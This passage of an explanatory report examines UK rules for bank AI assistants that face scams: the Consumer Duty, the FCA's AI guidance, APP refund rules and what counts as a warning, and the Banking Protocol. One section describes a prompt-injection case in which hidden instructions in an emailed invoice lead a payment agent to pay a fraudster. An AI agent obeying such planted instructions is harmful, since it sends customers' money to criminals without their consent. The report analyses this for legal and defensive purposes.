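*FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow-ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that the March 2026 review found firms doing too little testing and follow-up. The review covered financial communications generally, not scam warnings specifically. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement* (2026), the FCA did not intend its examples to create new requirements, but it expects firms to measure themselves against them. A bank that launches an assistant without evidence that customers understand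 its warnings would repeat a fault the FCA has already described.

### Customers in vulnerable circumstances

The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerability, FG21/1, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make her especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm does not take enough care. It groups the causes into health (such as dementia), life events (such as a recent bereavement), low resilience (such as having no savings) and low capability (such as a lack of confidence with technology). The Duty requires firms to pay attention to these customers' needs, and the FCA wants them to get outcomes as good as everyone else's.

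The FCA said in its 2026 priorities for payment firms that they still fell short in their treatment of vulnerable customers, and it promised action against those that did not improve, according to Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026).

Customers rarely describe themselves as vulnerable, so an assistant has to notice less direct signs. Suppose the customer adds, "My husband always dealt with the bank, but he died in September." This could justify shorter explanations, more time and an earlier hand-off, and the assistant should pass her words on to whoever takes over. It does not need to decide whether she counts as vulnerable. The call may also have frightened her too much to judge the story as she normally would, and a bank can foresee that even if nothing in her records suggests vulnerability.

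Software can also treat some groups worse than others without anyone intending it. The FCA's examples of failing to act in good faith include using AI that embeds or amplifies bias, unless the firm can objectively justify the difference in outcomes. An assistant might recognise a safe account scam when the customer writes fluent English but miss it when she is writing in her second language. The bank would notice this only if it compared detection rates between groups, because an excellent average could hide the problem.

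### Where the Duty stops

A customer cannot sue her bank for breaching the Duty. Section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets private individuals claim for losses caused by breaches of many FCA rules, but the FCA excluded the Duty from it. A customer in Mrs Philipp's position today would still need a claim in contract or under some other law. The FCA can investigate and fine the bank, and the ombudsman takes the Duty into account when deciding complaints. If a firm finds that its action or inaction has harmed customers, the FCA also expects it to put things right, which may mean paying compensation.

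The FCA states that the Duty does not protect customers from all potential harm, and that customers remain responsible for their decisions if firms have put them in a position to make good ones. Suppose the assistant clearly explains the scam to the customer, a member of staff confirms that nobody at the bank phoned her, and the bank refuses the payment. If she then sends £8,000 from an account at another bank and loses it, the first bank has probably still met its obligations.

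Regulation 82's limits on refusing payments also still apply, because the guidance does not require a firm to break other laws. But a bank that has her message, a contractual right to refuse the payment and the ability to delay it would have to explain to the FCA why it was reasonable to do nothing. The Duty therefore narrows the gap that *Philipp* left between a right to stop a payment and a duty to stop it, though only the FCA can enforce the Duty directly.

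### The FCA's decision not to write rules for AI

None of these rules mentions banking assistants, and the FCA does not plan to write separate rules for them. "We are not going to introduce new regulations for AI," an FCA official wrote in a blog post that FOW (2026) quoted in June. The regulator relies instead on the Duty, its own governance expectations, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their parts of a firm.

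The FCA had given a similar answer about mortgages in December 2025. *Consumer Duty and SM&CR already able to manage AI advice risks* (Tuahene, 2025) reported that some respondents to a consultation had asked for extra rules and defined standards for AI, and that the FCA told them its existing frameworks could manage the risks.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the existing rules apply, but did not ask for an AI rulebook.

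### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official who had helped to create the Duty, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), was published in July 2026 and concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Contributors wanted to know how to apply the rules to AI and did not ask to change them.

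Mills expects AI to make fraud faster, cheaper, more persuasive and harder to spot, through deepfakes and messages written for a particular victim. He argues that defences must develop at least as quickly, that firms will need many of the criminals' AI capabilities, and that they must share information with whoever can act on it before the harm grows. His prediction also matters for the rule on foreseeable harm, because a bank that has read it could not easily claim in 2027 that a cloned voice claiming to be from "the fraud team" was unforeseeable.

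Mills describes how independent AI is becoming by the role it leaves to the human. If an assistant fills in the £8,000 payment and the customer presses confirm, she is what he calls an approver. If a payment agent sends the money within limits she set earlier, she is an observer, who watches the results and may notice the problem only afterwards. He warns that responsibility becomes harder to trace as people move towards observing, especially if models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. He thinks the senior managers regime still applies, but that firms and regulators have yet to work out how it will operate for more autonomous systems.

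He also says that fast-changing models make outcome testing riskier. This supports retesting an assistant's scam warnings after every update.

### The guidance of October and November 2026

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. LawFuel reports that it covers three areas: the Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The examples add no new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). They cover matters such as testing results across customer groups, deciding who is responsible for a system, and preparing for disruption. For instance, if a bank's assistant fails on a Saturday night, the bank still needs a way for customers to report a scam.

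The FCA also confirmed that firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others. In a speech the same day, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that reports of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses. An update that left an assistant unable to recognise "safe account" scams for a week might well count as such a failure. Rusu also said that the FCA was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work.

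In November the FCA addressed AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator's main concern is software that moves money as well as giving information. A bank must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and how it would control those risks in real time. It should also prepare to deal with customers' own agents, which includes working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

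Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the FCA wants to guard against scams and make sure consumers can get support and redress. The regulator has also said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. Such a limit could protect the £8,000. If the customer's agent could pay only people she had paid before, the scammer would have to persuade her to approve the new payee, and the bank would have another chance to question her.

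### Whether AI needs rules of its own

One argument for specific rules is that firms have struggled to work out how general rules apply to new uses of AI, as LawFuel notes. Customers have little reason to feel safe if their bank is guessing what the rules require. More fundamentally, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She asked how customers would give agents secure consent, and who would be liable for a fraudulent transaction.

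The FCA replies that rules about outcomes can adapt to technology that nobody foresaw when it wrote them. Mills agrees and points out that developers released more than 20 frontier models while he was preparing his review. Detailed rules written for the first of those models might have been out of date before he finished.

The industry mostly agrees with the FCA. UK Finance (2025) argued that premature rules on agents could slow useful products. TheCityUK, another financial trade body, reported in its response, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, that some members wanted worked examples while others feared that these would come to be treated as rules. Both bodies represent firms that would have to comply with any new rules, so their opposition is not surprising.

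For the customer with the £8,000, the general rules already mean that a bank cannot reasonably let its assistant ignore the safe account story, so no AI-specific rules are needed on this basic point. The general rules are less helpful where careful banks might disagree, such as on how many scams an assistant may miss or how long a customer may wait for the fraud team.

The FCA's argument about the pace of change works well for detection rates, because a rate that is impressive today may be poor next year. It is much weaker for waiting times, because money leaves an account just as quickly whichever model the bank uses. The FCA could therefore set a maximum wait for someone reporting a scam without rewriting it for each new generation of AI.

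The regulator may change its position on payment agents first. The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change to support them.

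## The UK refund rules and what counts as a warning

If the £8,000 reaches the scammer, the customer's bank will usually have to refund almost all of it. The common law gave Mrs Philipp no right to a refund from Barclays, but since 7 October 2024 the PSR has required banks and payment firms to reimburse most victims of APP scams. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent in ignoring its warning. A general warning about fraud does not count, so the assistant's wording can affect who bears the loss.

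### Who and what the rules cover

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the rules, which protect individuals, very small businesses and small charities. They apply when someone deceives a customer into paying an account she does not control, if the payment is between UK accounts and goes over Faster Payments or CHAPS (the Bank of England's system for large same-day transfers). Every type of APP scam qualifies, including those where the customer paid the person she meant to pay but he had lied about what the payment was for.

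The rules do not cover:

- international payments, such as the Philipps' transfers to the Emirates
- payments over other systems, for instance when a customer moves money to her own account at a crypto exchange and pays the scammer in cryptocurrency
- payments for an unlawful purpose
- disputes with a genuine supplier over goods that are faulty or never arrive
- accounts at credit unions, municipal banks and national savings banks.

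In a safe account scam, the caller may tell the customer that the new account is in her own name, but the refund rules can still apply if he controls it. They also apply to scams with several steps, such as when he gets her to move the £8,000 to her own account at another bank and then on to him. If a customer mentions a "safe account", the assistant should therefore record who opened it and who can log in to it.

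### How a claim works

When a customer reports a scam to her bank, the bank has two hours to notify the receiving firm. It must consider any evidence from that firm, but it alone decides whether the claim qualifies, and it must give her its reasons in writing.

The bank normally has five business days to pay. It can "stop the clock" while it waits for information it has requested, such as whether she is vulnerable, but it must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day. Suppose she reports the scam on Thursday 10 December 2026 to a bank in England that works Monday to Friday. Her refund is due by 17 December, or by 2 February 2027 if the bank has to keep stopping the clock.

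The PSR required banks to include the right to a refund in their customer contracts by 9 April 2025. A customer can therefore enforce that right in court, which she cannot do with the Consumer Duty. She can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

### What each party pays

Once the bank has refunded the customer, it can claim half the money from the receiving firm. The PSR wanted receiving firms to share the cost because they provide the accounts that scammers use.

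A scam victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim, which the PSR allowed so that customers would still have a reason to be careful. The bank also need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. This limit applies to the whole scam, so a victim who sent £120,000 in three payments is subject to a single £85,000 limit.

| Loss | Customer receives | Customer loses | Her bank pays | Receiving firm pays |
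|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8,000, with the £100 excess | £7,900 | £100 | £3,950 | £3,950 |
| £8,000, if her bank waives the excess | £8,000 | £0 | £4,050 | £3,950 |
| £120,000, if the excess comes off the loss before the limit applies | £85,000 | £35,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 |
| £120,000, if the excess comes off the £85,000 | £84,900 | £35,100 | £42,450 | £42,450 |

A bank that waives the £100 excess pays all of it, because firms calculate the receiving firm's half as if the customer had paid the excess. For the larger loss, the order in which the bank applies the two limits changes the result by only £100. The victim loses at least £35,000 either way, unless her bank chooses to pay more than the rules require.

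The split gives the customer's bank a reason to make its assistant good at spotting scams, since stopping her payment saves the bank about £3,950. Refusing her refund afterwards would save it the same amount, so the grounds for refusal need to be narrow.

### The consumer standard of caution

A bank can reject an otherwise valid claim if the customer took part in the fraud herself, or if gross negligence led her to fall short of the consumer standard of caution. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) lists the four things that the standard expects of her:

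- to have regard to interventions by her bank, the police or the National Crime Agency
- to report the scam promptly once she learns of it or suspects it, and no later than 13 months after the last payment
- to answer reasonable and proportionate questions from her bank about the claim
- to let the bank report the scam to the police, or report it herself if the bank asks.

The PSR interprets gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness", which is worse than ordinary negligence. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and may not use its terms and conditions to shift that burden or to add a fifth expectation. For example, its terms could not deny refunds to anyone who ignores the assistant.

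Only the expectation about interventions covers what the customer does before she pays. If the scammer persuades her to tell the assistant that the £8,000 is for a kitchen, the lie does not seem to breach the standard by itself, because the expectation that she answer the bank's questions applies only once she claims a refund. The bank would have to argue that by lying she disregarded its intervention.

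The assistant can also affect whether a customer reports a scam promptly. A bank must not hold a delay against her if the bank's own reporting system caused it. If she types "I think that call was a scam" and the assistant sends her to a page about changing her address, the bank can't hold the lost time against her.

### What a warning must contain

*The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (Payment Systems Regulator, 2023) defines the interventions that a bank can use to refuse a refund, and banks must have regard to it. Its definition is much narrower than the legal text's "any intervention", which might seem to include the fraud warnings that customers tap past every week.

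Under paragraph 1.8, the intervention must be specific and directed at the customer, and it must clearly convey how likely the bank thinks it is that the payment is a scam. Telling the customer to "be careful" is not enough, because it gives no indication of that likelihood. Police warnings count on the same terms, so the officer's visits to the Philipps are the sort of intervention the PSR had in mind.

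Paragraph 1.9 leaves firms to develop their own methods. It doesn't prevent a bank from intervening through an AI assistant or give more weight to messages written by staff.

Paragraph 1.10 requires the intervention to be "consumer, scam, and transaction specific". The bank cannot rely on vague wording or on a warning that routinely accompanies most payments of a similar type. It must also bring a written warning to the customer's attention, so a page on its website about safe account scams would not count.

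Under paragraph 1.11, the bank has to demonstrate that it tailored the intervention to this customer's payment, so it needs to keep the message she saw. A template or a note that "a scam warning was given" would prove very little. The intervention can come before or after she gives the payment instruction, so a message in the chat qualifies even if she has not yet opened the payment screen.

### Three messages for the same payment

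The table applies paragraphs 1.8 to 1.11 to three replies the assistant could give a customer who has told it about the call and the safe account.

| The assistant's reply | Specific? | Conveys how likely a scam is? | Can the bank rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fraudsters can be very convincing. Only continue if you are sure this payment is genuine." | No. It would fit any payment by any customer. | No | No |
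| "Some scammers pretend to be a bank's fraud team. You may want to check who called before you send this £8,000." | Mostly. It names the right scam and the amount. | No | Probably not |
| "This is a scam. You told me our fraud team asked you to move £8,000 to a safe account. We never ask for that, so your caller is a criminal. Hang up and do not send the money." | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an intervention, though she may still be entitled to a refund |

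The hint about "some scammers" is more useful than the boilerplate, and it might make some customers stop. But the customer still has to estimate a risk that the bank has already recognised. The scammer can also easily counter the hint by saying he is calling to protect her from those people.

Its fault is that it doesn't give the likelihood of a scam. The PSR asks for an assessment of probability, so an assistant can be uncertain if it states how uncertain it is. If the customer had written only that the bank wanted her savings "somewhere secure until Monday", the assistant could have replied, "This is probably a scam, because we don't ask customers to move savings for safety. Who told you to do it?"

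If an assistant called every unusual payment a scam, its warnings would soon appear on most large payments to new payees, and the bank could no longer rely on them under paragraph 1.10, however alarming they sounded.

### If she pays anyway

If the assistant tells her plainly that this is a scam and she sends the £8,000 anyway, she may still have had regard to the warning. Under paragraph 1.12, having regard to an intervention means weighing it before deciding, not obeying it. A customer who rings the number on her card to check has tried to take the warning seriously, even if she reaches the scammer because he has stayed on the line.

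Under paragraph 1.13, banks must not automatically treat a customer as grossly negligent because she went ahead after an intervention. They must consider how specific the intervention was, how certain it sounded, how complex the scam was, whether she has made similar claims before, and whether the scammer had manipulated her or held her "in thrall". The last factor will often help the customer in a safe account scam. The caller may have told her that thieves inside the bank control the assistant, and then a firm warning could make his story more convincing.

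Under paragraph 1.14, a customer's history of similar claims may be a sign of vulnerability rather than carelessness, and the bank must take care not to confuse the two.

Paragraph 1.15 is the most awkward for banks. It requires a bank to consider whether it should have paused or stopped the payment itself, and states that talking to a customer about a payment does not make her solely responsible for assessing the risk. The PSR refers to a bank that "personally engages" with a customer and probably had staff in mind, but the same reasoning applies to an assistant, because the bank still has the power to delay the payment and usually a contractual right to refuse it.

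This makes it hard for a bank to rely on even an excellent warning if it took no other action. If the assistant was sure enough to write "This is a scam", the bank must explain why it sent the money minutes later. A plain warning is the bank's best evidence that the customer was careless, but it also shows that the bank knew about the scam. The bank would be in a much stronger position if it had also held the payment and had someone speak to the customer.

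### Vulnerable customers

A bank cannot use the caution exception if a customer's vulnerability made it materially harder for her to resist the scam. It cannot deduct the excess either, so a vulnerable customer would get back the full £8,000. The £85,000 limit still applies.

The test uses the FCA's definition of vulnerability, but the bank must also consider how the customer's circumstances affected her in this scam. If she told the assistant that her husband had always dealt with the bank and died in September, she could argue that she did not know what a real call from the bank sounds like. A customer with poor hearing who fell for a scam carried out entirely in writing would find it harder to show that the hearing loss played a part.

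The chat may be the best evidence on this point, because the customer wrote her messages before anyone had thought about a refund. She could therefore win the refund because of the chat, even if it also contains a perfect warning.

### How much money victims get back

In the first 18 months of the rules, to the end of March 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026, updated 30 July). Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. They rejected 3% for lack of caution over the whole period and about 2%, or 1,700 claims, in the first quarter of 2026.

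The 88% is the share of lost money that was returned on claims within the rules, not the chance that a scam victim gets a refund. It leaves out roughly 136,800 of the approximately 438,300 claims customers made, nearly a third, because firms decided they fell outside the rules. It also leaves out scams in which both accounts were at the same firm. However, it counts losses above £85,000 as money not returned, which makes it lower than it would be if it measured only what firms had to pay.

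The PSR sees no indication that customers have become significantly less careful, and cites the low number of rejected claims. This is weak evidence, because a rejection shows only that a bank thought it could prove gross negligence. A better reason to doubt that refunds have made people careless is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 PSR survey were aware of the policy. Behaviour could still change as awareness grows.

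### Whether the rules reduced fraud

The PSR's figures cannot show whether the rules prevented any scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) treated this as a central question and estimated that losses fell by £73 million a year.

Frontier collected monthly data from 23 firms that together handle 95% of Faster Payments, surveyed firms and held 25 interviews. It compared the first year of the rules with April to December 2023, and left out the months in between because firms were already preparing. It dated each scam by when the customer paid. To compare early and late months fairly, it measured losses using only scams that victims reported within six months. This leaves out many investment scams, which by one estimate take victims 18 months on average to report.

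After allowing for a regular summer peak, Frontier found that monthly losses were about 21% lower than before. The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected firms to use as a comparison. It instead checked whether fraud had fallen most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all.

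This pattern is evidence that the rules helped, and one firm told Frontier that they were "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls. But firms with unusually high fraud rates might have improved anyway, since they had more basic controls left to add. Frontier accepts that this may explain some of the change, and it does not claim to know how much of the fall the rules caused.

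The balance of costs and benefits is also uncertain. Frontier estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding an estimate for scams not yet reported, and attributing the whole £39 million rise in international scams to the rules, changes the result to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the benefits are probably larger, because fraud would have grown without the rules.

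The evidence that victims get more money back is firmer. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all APP losses, including losses that the rules do not cover. But results differed widely between firms, from 21% to 94%. Some of the gap comes from how firms record their data and what kinds of scam their customers meet, and some from how they apply the rules:

- One firm rejected more than 25% of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none.
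- Firms identified the customer as vulnerable in anything from 2% to 38% of claims.
- Firms that had belonged to an earlier voluntary refund code deducted an excess in 53% of cases, against 93% at other firms.
- Former members of the code refunded on average 37% of the money above the £85,000 limit, but some firms refunded none of it.

The customer with the £8,000 could therefore have the same conversation with two banks' assistants and get a full refund from one bank but nothing from the other.

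Frontier also found that sending firms recovered 16% of the value of qualifying claims from receiving accounts, which combined refund figures do not show. If her payment goes through, most of any refund will probably come from the sending and receiving firms, not from the scammer.

### What banks object to

Firms told Frontier that the caution exception is hard to use even when they believe a customer was careless. The PSR partly intended this, since it put the burden of proof on firms. Their complaint would be stronger if they could show that they gave specific warnings of the kind the guidance requires and still had to pay.

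A few firms also suspect that more customers are inventing scams to claim refunds. Firms rejected 0.2% of claims for this reason, but that figure covers only the cases they could prove.

Smaller firms worry about cost. Most firms' refund bills either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one firm's rose by 2.6% of revenue. Smaller receiving firms also find that large banks sometimes don't want to investigate low-value claims that the smaller firms want to examine before anyone pays.

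The broadest objection is that the rules charge banks for scams that begin elsewhere. Most scams start online, yet social media platforms and telecoms companies pay nothing under the scheme. Frontier notes the argument that the rules may miss the companies best placed to reduce fraud. This is a good argument for making those companies contribute too. It is weaker in the £8,000 case, where the customer has described the scam to her own bank, which can still stop the payment.

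### The argument over gross negligence

The legal scholar Braithwaite (2026), in *Gross Negligence in Bank Payments Law*, criticises the caution standard for a different reason. She would keep a conduct test for customers but wants regulators to define gross negligence, which neither the refund rules nor the laws on unauthorised payments do. The phrase "a significant degree of carelessness" restates the term without showing how much carelessness counts as gross negligence.

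Without a definition, decision-makers borrow from disputes between commercial parties. In one such dispute, over JP Morgan's payments of about a billion dollars, the judge looked for mistakes that were shocking or even "jaw-dropping". Braithwaite objects that judges in these cases are working out what two sophisticated parties meant by their contract. A refund scheme for the public has other purposes, including fairness and trust in banks.

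She reviewed a random sample of 46 ombudsman decisions from 2015 to 2025, mostly from before the refund rules. The ombudsman ruled on gross negligence in 26 of them and found it in four. Some decisions quoted case law, some compared the customer with a reasonable person, and some did not explain the test. In one of the four, the customer had kept paying into an investment after a warning that it was probably a scam, and had not given his bank a full account when it called him.

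Braithwaite also finds the standard needlessly complicated. If victims should let the bank tell the police, the rules could simply make that a condition of a refund, with exceptions for people who are afraid. Instead, the bank must decide whether a victim who refused did so through gross negligence. And because scams work by manipulation, so many victims may count as vulnerable that the standard, including its parts about cooperating with the police, rarely applies.

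A definition could produce an unfair result in a case nobody foresaw. Braithwaite accepts this, but thinks that careful drafting would help and that the ombudsman could still decide what is fair and reasonable. She discusses a wording from a European working paper but does not propose her own. Under that wording, the bank would have to prove serious fault and show that the customer knew, or should have known, of a specific risk of fraud.

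That wording would make an assistant's messages more important. A bank that sent only boilerplate warnings would have little hope of showing that the customer knew of a specific risk, whereas the message "This is a scam" would be strong evidence that she did. The difficult case is a customer who reads the warning but believes the scammer's explanation for it, and any useful definition would have to settle whether she "knew" of the risk. Braithwaite wants the definition to reflect how vulnerable an ordinary customer is at such moments, and to come with guidance based on evidence about what personalised warnings achieve.

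Because so few claims are rejected, the vagueness probably doesn't cost most victims any money. It matters more to customers of the firm that rejected a quarter of its claims, who cannot easily tell whether their bank is applying the test correctly.

### When the scammer deceives a payment agent

The refund rules assume that the scammer deceives a person. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the defence and security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, Arzu Abbasova describes a case in which no person is deceived. A very small business lets a payment agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to use new bank details, a technique called prompt injection. The agent pays the fraudster without the owner clicking on or approving anything.

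The business might claim that the payment was unauthorised, in which case the bank would have to refund it promptly. But *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* allow a customer to consent to payments in advance, and the bank can argue that the owner did so by giving the agent authority to pay invoices. The owner can reply that this authority covered paying suppliers, not someone who hid instructions in an invoice.

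The business might instead claim under the APP refund rules, which protect firms of its size. Those rules define a scam as someone manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", but here the fraudster manipulated software. Abbasova concludes that the payment may count as authorised, which would rule out the other route, and may also fall outside the refund rules because no human was deceived.

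Suppose the customer with the £8,000 has a payment agent, and a scammer posing as the bank's fraud team sends it a message. If the agent moves the money without consulting her, she could be entitled to £8,000 as the victim of an unauthorised payment, to £7,900 after the excess under the APP rules, or to nothing. If the scammer instead phones her and deceives her into telling the agent to pay, her claim looks like any other APP claim.

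The caution standard is also a poor fit for agents. A bank must bring a written warning to the customer's attention, so if her agent received the warning and carried on, the bank probably could not refuse her a refund on that basis. To rely on its intervention, a bank would need a way to reach her directly before it releases the money.

Whether the payment was authorised may depend on the terms she set for the agent. If she allowed it to pay only existing payees, using account details the bank had checked, a payment to a new account falls outside her consent, and she has a good argument that it was unauthorised. Her argument is much weaker if she let the agent choose whom to pay.

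The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might extend the APP approach by analogy, so that the sending and receiving firms share the loss up to £85,000. It warns that the total cost could be large because agents can make many payments quickly. This may be one reason for banks to refuse agents' instructions. Albu reports that the FCA has asked firms to weigh the liabilities that accepting such instructions could create.

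### Changes planned for 2027

According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions need to change for payments by AI agents.

The PSR is reviewing the refund rules separately. It plans to consult formally in December 2026 and decide in May 2027, with changes taking effect within six months of the decision (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The planned subjects include guidance on the caution standard, payments between a customer's own accounts, and claims that firms cannot resolve within 35 business days. The PSR is also considering the 13-month reporting limit. Payments by deceived agents are not on its list, although it may still change the scope.

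Banks must apply the PSR's December 2023 guidance to their assistants' conversations until the PSR revises it. It would help banks most if the PSR added examples of warnings that meet the standard. The examples could show how a bank should express a risk it is unsure about, and whether a conversation with software counts as engaging with a customer "personally".

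## What trained bank staff do when they suspect a scam

UK banks have had a procedure for scams in progress, the Banking Protocol, since 2016. When an employee suspects that a criminal is behind a customer's withdrawal or payment, they question the customer in private and can call the police, who send officers immediately. The scheme began in branches because many victims were going there to withdraw cash. The protocol shows what banks expect competent staff to do when they hear a story like the one the customer with the £8,000 has told the assistant.

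UK Finance developed the scheme with local police forces and National Trading Standards, a consumer protection body. It started as a London pilot in October 2016, according to Police Professional's *Rapid fraud response saves almost £25 million*, and all 45 UK police forces had adopted it by March 2018. Building societies, credit unions and the Post Office use it too.

### The Banking Protocol in a branch

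When a customer comes to a branch, the cashier first has to notice that something is wrong. According to Surrey Police, staff learn to spot customers who seem to be under pressure or may have been coached by a criminal. UK Finance's *Banking Protocol scheme is going from strength to strength* reports that fraudsters often accompany their victims to the branch.

If a payment looks out of character, staff ask about it. *Bank anti-fraud protections to cover telephone and online banking*, written by Cavaglieri for the consumer group Which?, gives two typical questions: what the money is for, and whether anyone claiming to be from the police or the bank's fraud department has been in touch. The second question is better for a safe account scam, because a customer with a cover story has an answer ready for the first but may not expect to be asked directly about the caller.

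Staff try to have this conversation away from the counter. An elderly customer in Stowmarket, Suffolk, asked to withdraw £19,000 and said it was urgent. Through what UK Finance calls "sensitive questioning in a private room", staff learned that someone posing as the tax authority had threatened the customer with prison over an unpaid bill.

If the answers confirm the suspicion, staff dial 999 and try to keep the customer in the branch, according to Matthew Barber, a police and crime commissioner. Officers come to the branch, find out what has happened and arrest any suspects who are still nearby. In April 2025 two customers returned to their branch because a roofing company that had already taken £16,000 for work on their gutters wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both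 occupants, according to UK Finance.

To prevent a repeat, the bank and the police may then refer the customer to social services, give her advice on fraud and put extra checks on her future payments. Officers identified 1,149 potentially vulnerable adults through this work in the first half of 2020, according to Action Fraud's *Bank branch staff and police team up*. Police can also tell a bank about a vulnerable customer through a separate scheme, the Vulnerable Victims Notification, which Surrey Police helped to develop. Banks often knew nothing about the person's circumstances until the notice arrived. Banks received 741 notices in 2025, and 32 of the 45 forces now send them.

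An intervention can be unpleasant for the customer. Ms P tried to withdraw the rest of her balance at a NatWest branch. The bank had recorded her as vulnerable, she had made other cash withdrawals that day, and NatWest said she gave contradictory answers about why she wanted more. Staff called the police. Ms P told the Financial Ombudsman Service that staff kept her waiting for an hour and said only that they were carrying out checks. Whether or not a scammer was involved, a customer treated this way has some reason to feel that the bank saw her as a suspect.

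### When nobody is at a counter

Customers now make nearly all scam payments through an app or website, where no cashier is watching. In 2020 the industry began extending the Protocol to telephone and online banking. Under the plan UK Finance described that year, the bank would first ask the customer to complete the payment at a branch, where staff could question her and use the ordinary Protocol if necessary. If she could not travel, because of a disability for instance, call-centre staff could alert the police, who would visit her at home.

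In an early case, telephone banking staff reported a suspicious payment and police stopped a customer from sending £165,000 to a romance fraudster. According to Credit Connect's *Banking Protocol scheme stops £202m of fraud*, 42 of the 45 police forces had signed up to the extended scheme by around the end of 2021, when the total fraud prevented reached £202 million.

Asking the customer to come into her branch avoids the risk that she mistakes a genuine call from the bank for another scam, because she can be fairly sure that the people behind the counter work there. But she has to agree to go, and while she decides, the scammer can tell her what to say there or claim that the branch staff are in on the theft.

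The procedure also takes hours or days, so it works only if the bank stops the money first. A cashier can withhold the cash. Online, the bank has to put the payment on hold, and the law now allows four business days, which is long enough for a branch appointment or a police visit.

Staff also need to know about the payment, and in online banking, software usually has to flag it. For the £8,000 payment, the assistant is in the position of the cashier who notices something odd. If it alerts the fraud team, an employee can hold the payment, phone the customer and ask her to come to a branch, or send the police to her home if she can't. Without that alert, the Protocol may never start, however well staff are trained.

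### How much the Protocol prevents

UK Finance publishes yearly figures for the scheme. Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme* (2023) gives the 2022 figures, and the newest figures cover 2025. Except for 2018, the averages are calculated from the totals.

| Period | Fraud "prevented" | Emergency calls | Arrests | Average per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £38m | 4,240 | 231 | £8,960 |
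| 2022 | £55.5m | 11,643 | 197 | £4,770 |
| 2025 | £58.8m | 12,034 | 136 | £4,890 |
| Launch to end of 2022 | £258.2m | 45,488 | 1,202 | £5,680 |
| Launch to end of 2025 | £433m | over 81,000 | 1,662 | about £5,300 |

The amount of fraud the scheme prevents has stopped growing. It averaged about £58 million a year from 2023 to 2025, close to the 2022 figure, while losses to APP scams rose. Arrests have fallen from one for every 18 calls in 2018 to one for every 88 in 2025. A plausible reason is that more of the criminals now operate by phone or online, so officers who reach the branch find only the victim.

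"Prevented" seems to mean the amount a customer was trying to withdraw or send when staff rang the police. This differs from the amount the Protocol saved, because some customers would have changed their minds anyway, or another of the bank's checks would have caught the payment. Others leave the branch with their money and send it later from their phone, as Mrs Philipp tried to do three days after Barclays froze her account. Staff also sometimes stop genuine payments.

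Other errors could make the figures too low. The roofers might have gone on to demand more than the £15,000, and the figures probably miss customers whom a cashier talked out of paying without calling anyone. UK Finance has no comparison group of similar customers whose bank staff did not use the Protocol, so nobody can say how far the errors in each direction cancel out.

The total can't be compared with APP losses either, because much of it is cash, and handing banknotes to a courier is not a bank transfer. The people helped were typically over 65, according to 2020 police data reported in Credit Connect's *Bank staff work with the police to stop £19m of fraud*, so success with them is only weak evidence about what would work with a 30-year-old typing into an app.

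### A trial of staff training in the United States

Better evidence on whether training helps comes from AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over. Its online course for bank employees, BankSafe, takes about an hour. Trainees play a teller, watch videos of real situations and practise asking questions. As they answer, they see how much money they could have saved the customer.

AARP describes how a trained employee responded to a suspected scam at a Fifth Third branch in Columbus, Ohio. A visibly shaken woman in her sixties asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat and turned down both a cheque and a wire transfer. India Pitts, the branch manager, took her into an office and asked about the boat, which the woman could not describe. After 20 minutes, the woman explained that someone claiming to be a sheriff had phoned and said she would be arrested for missing jury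 duty unless she put the money into a cryptocurrency machine.

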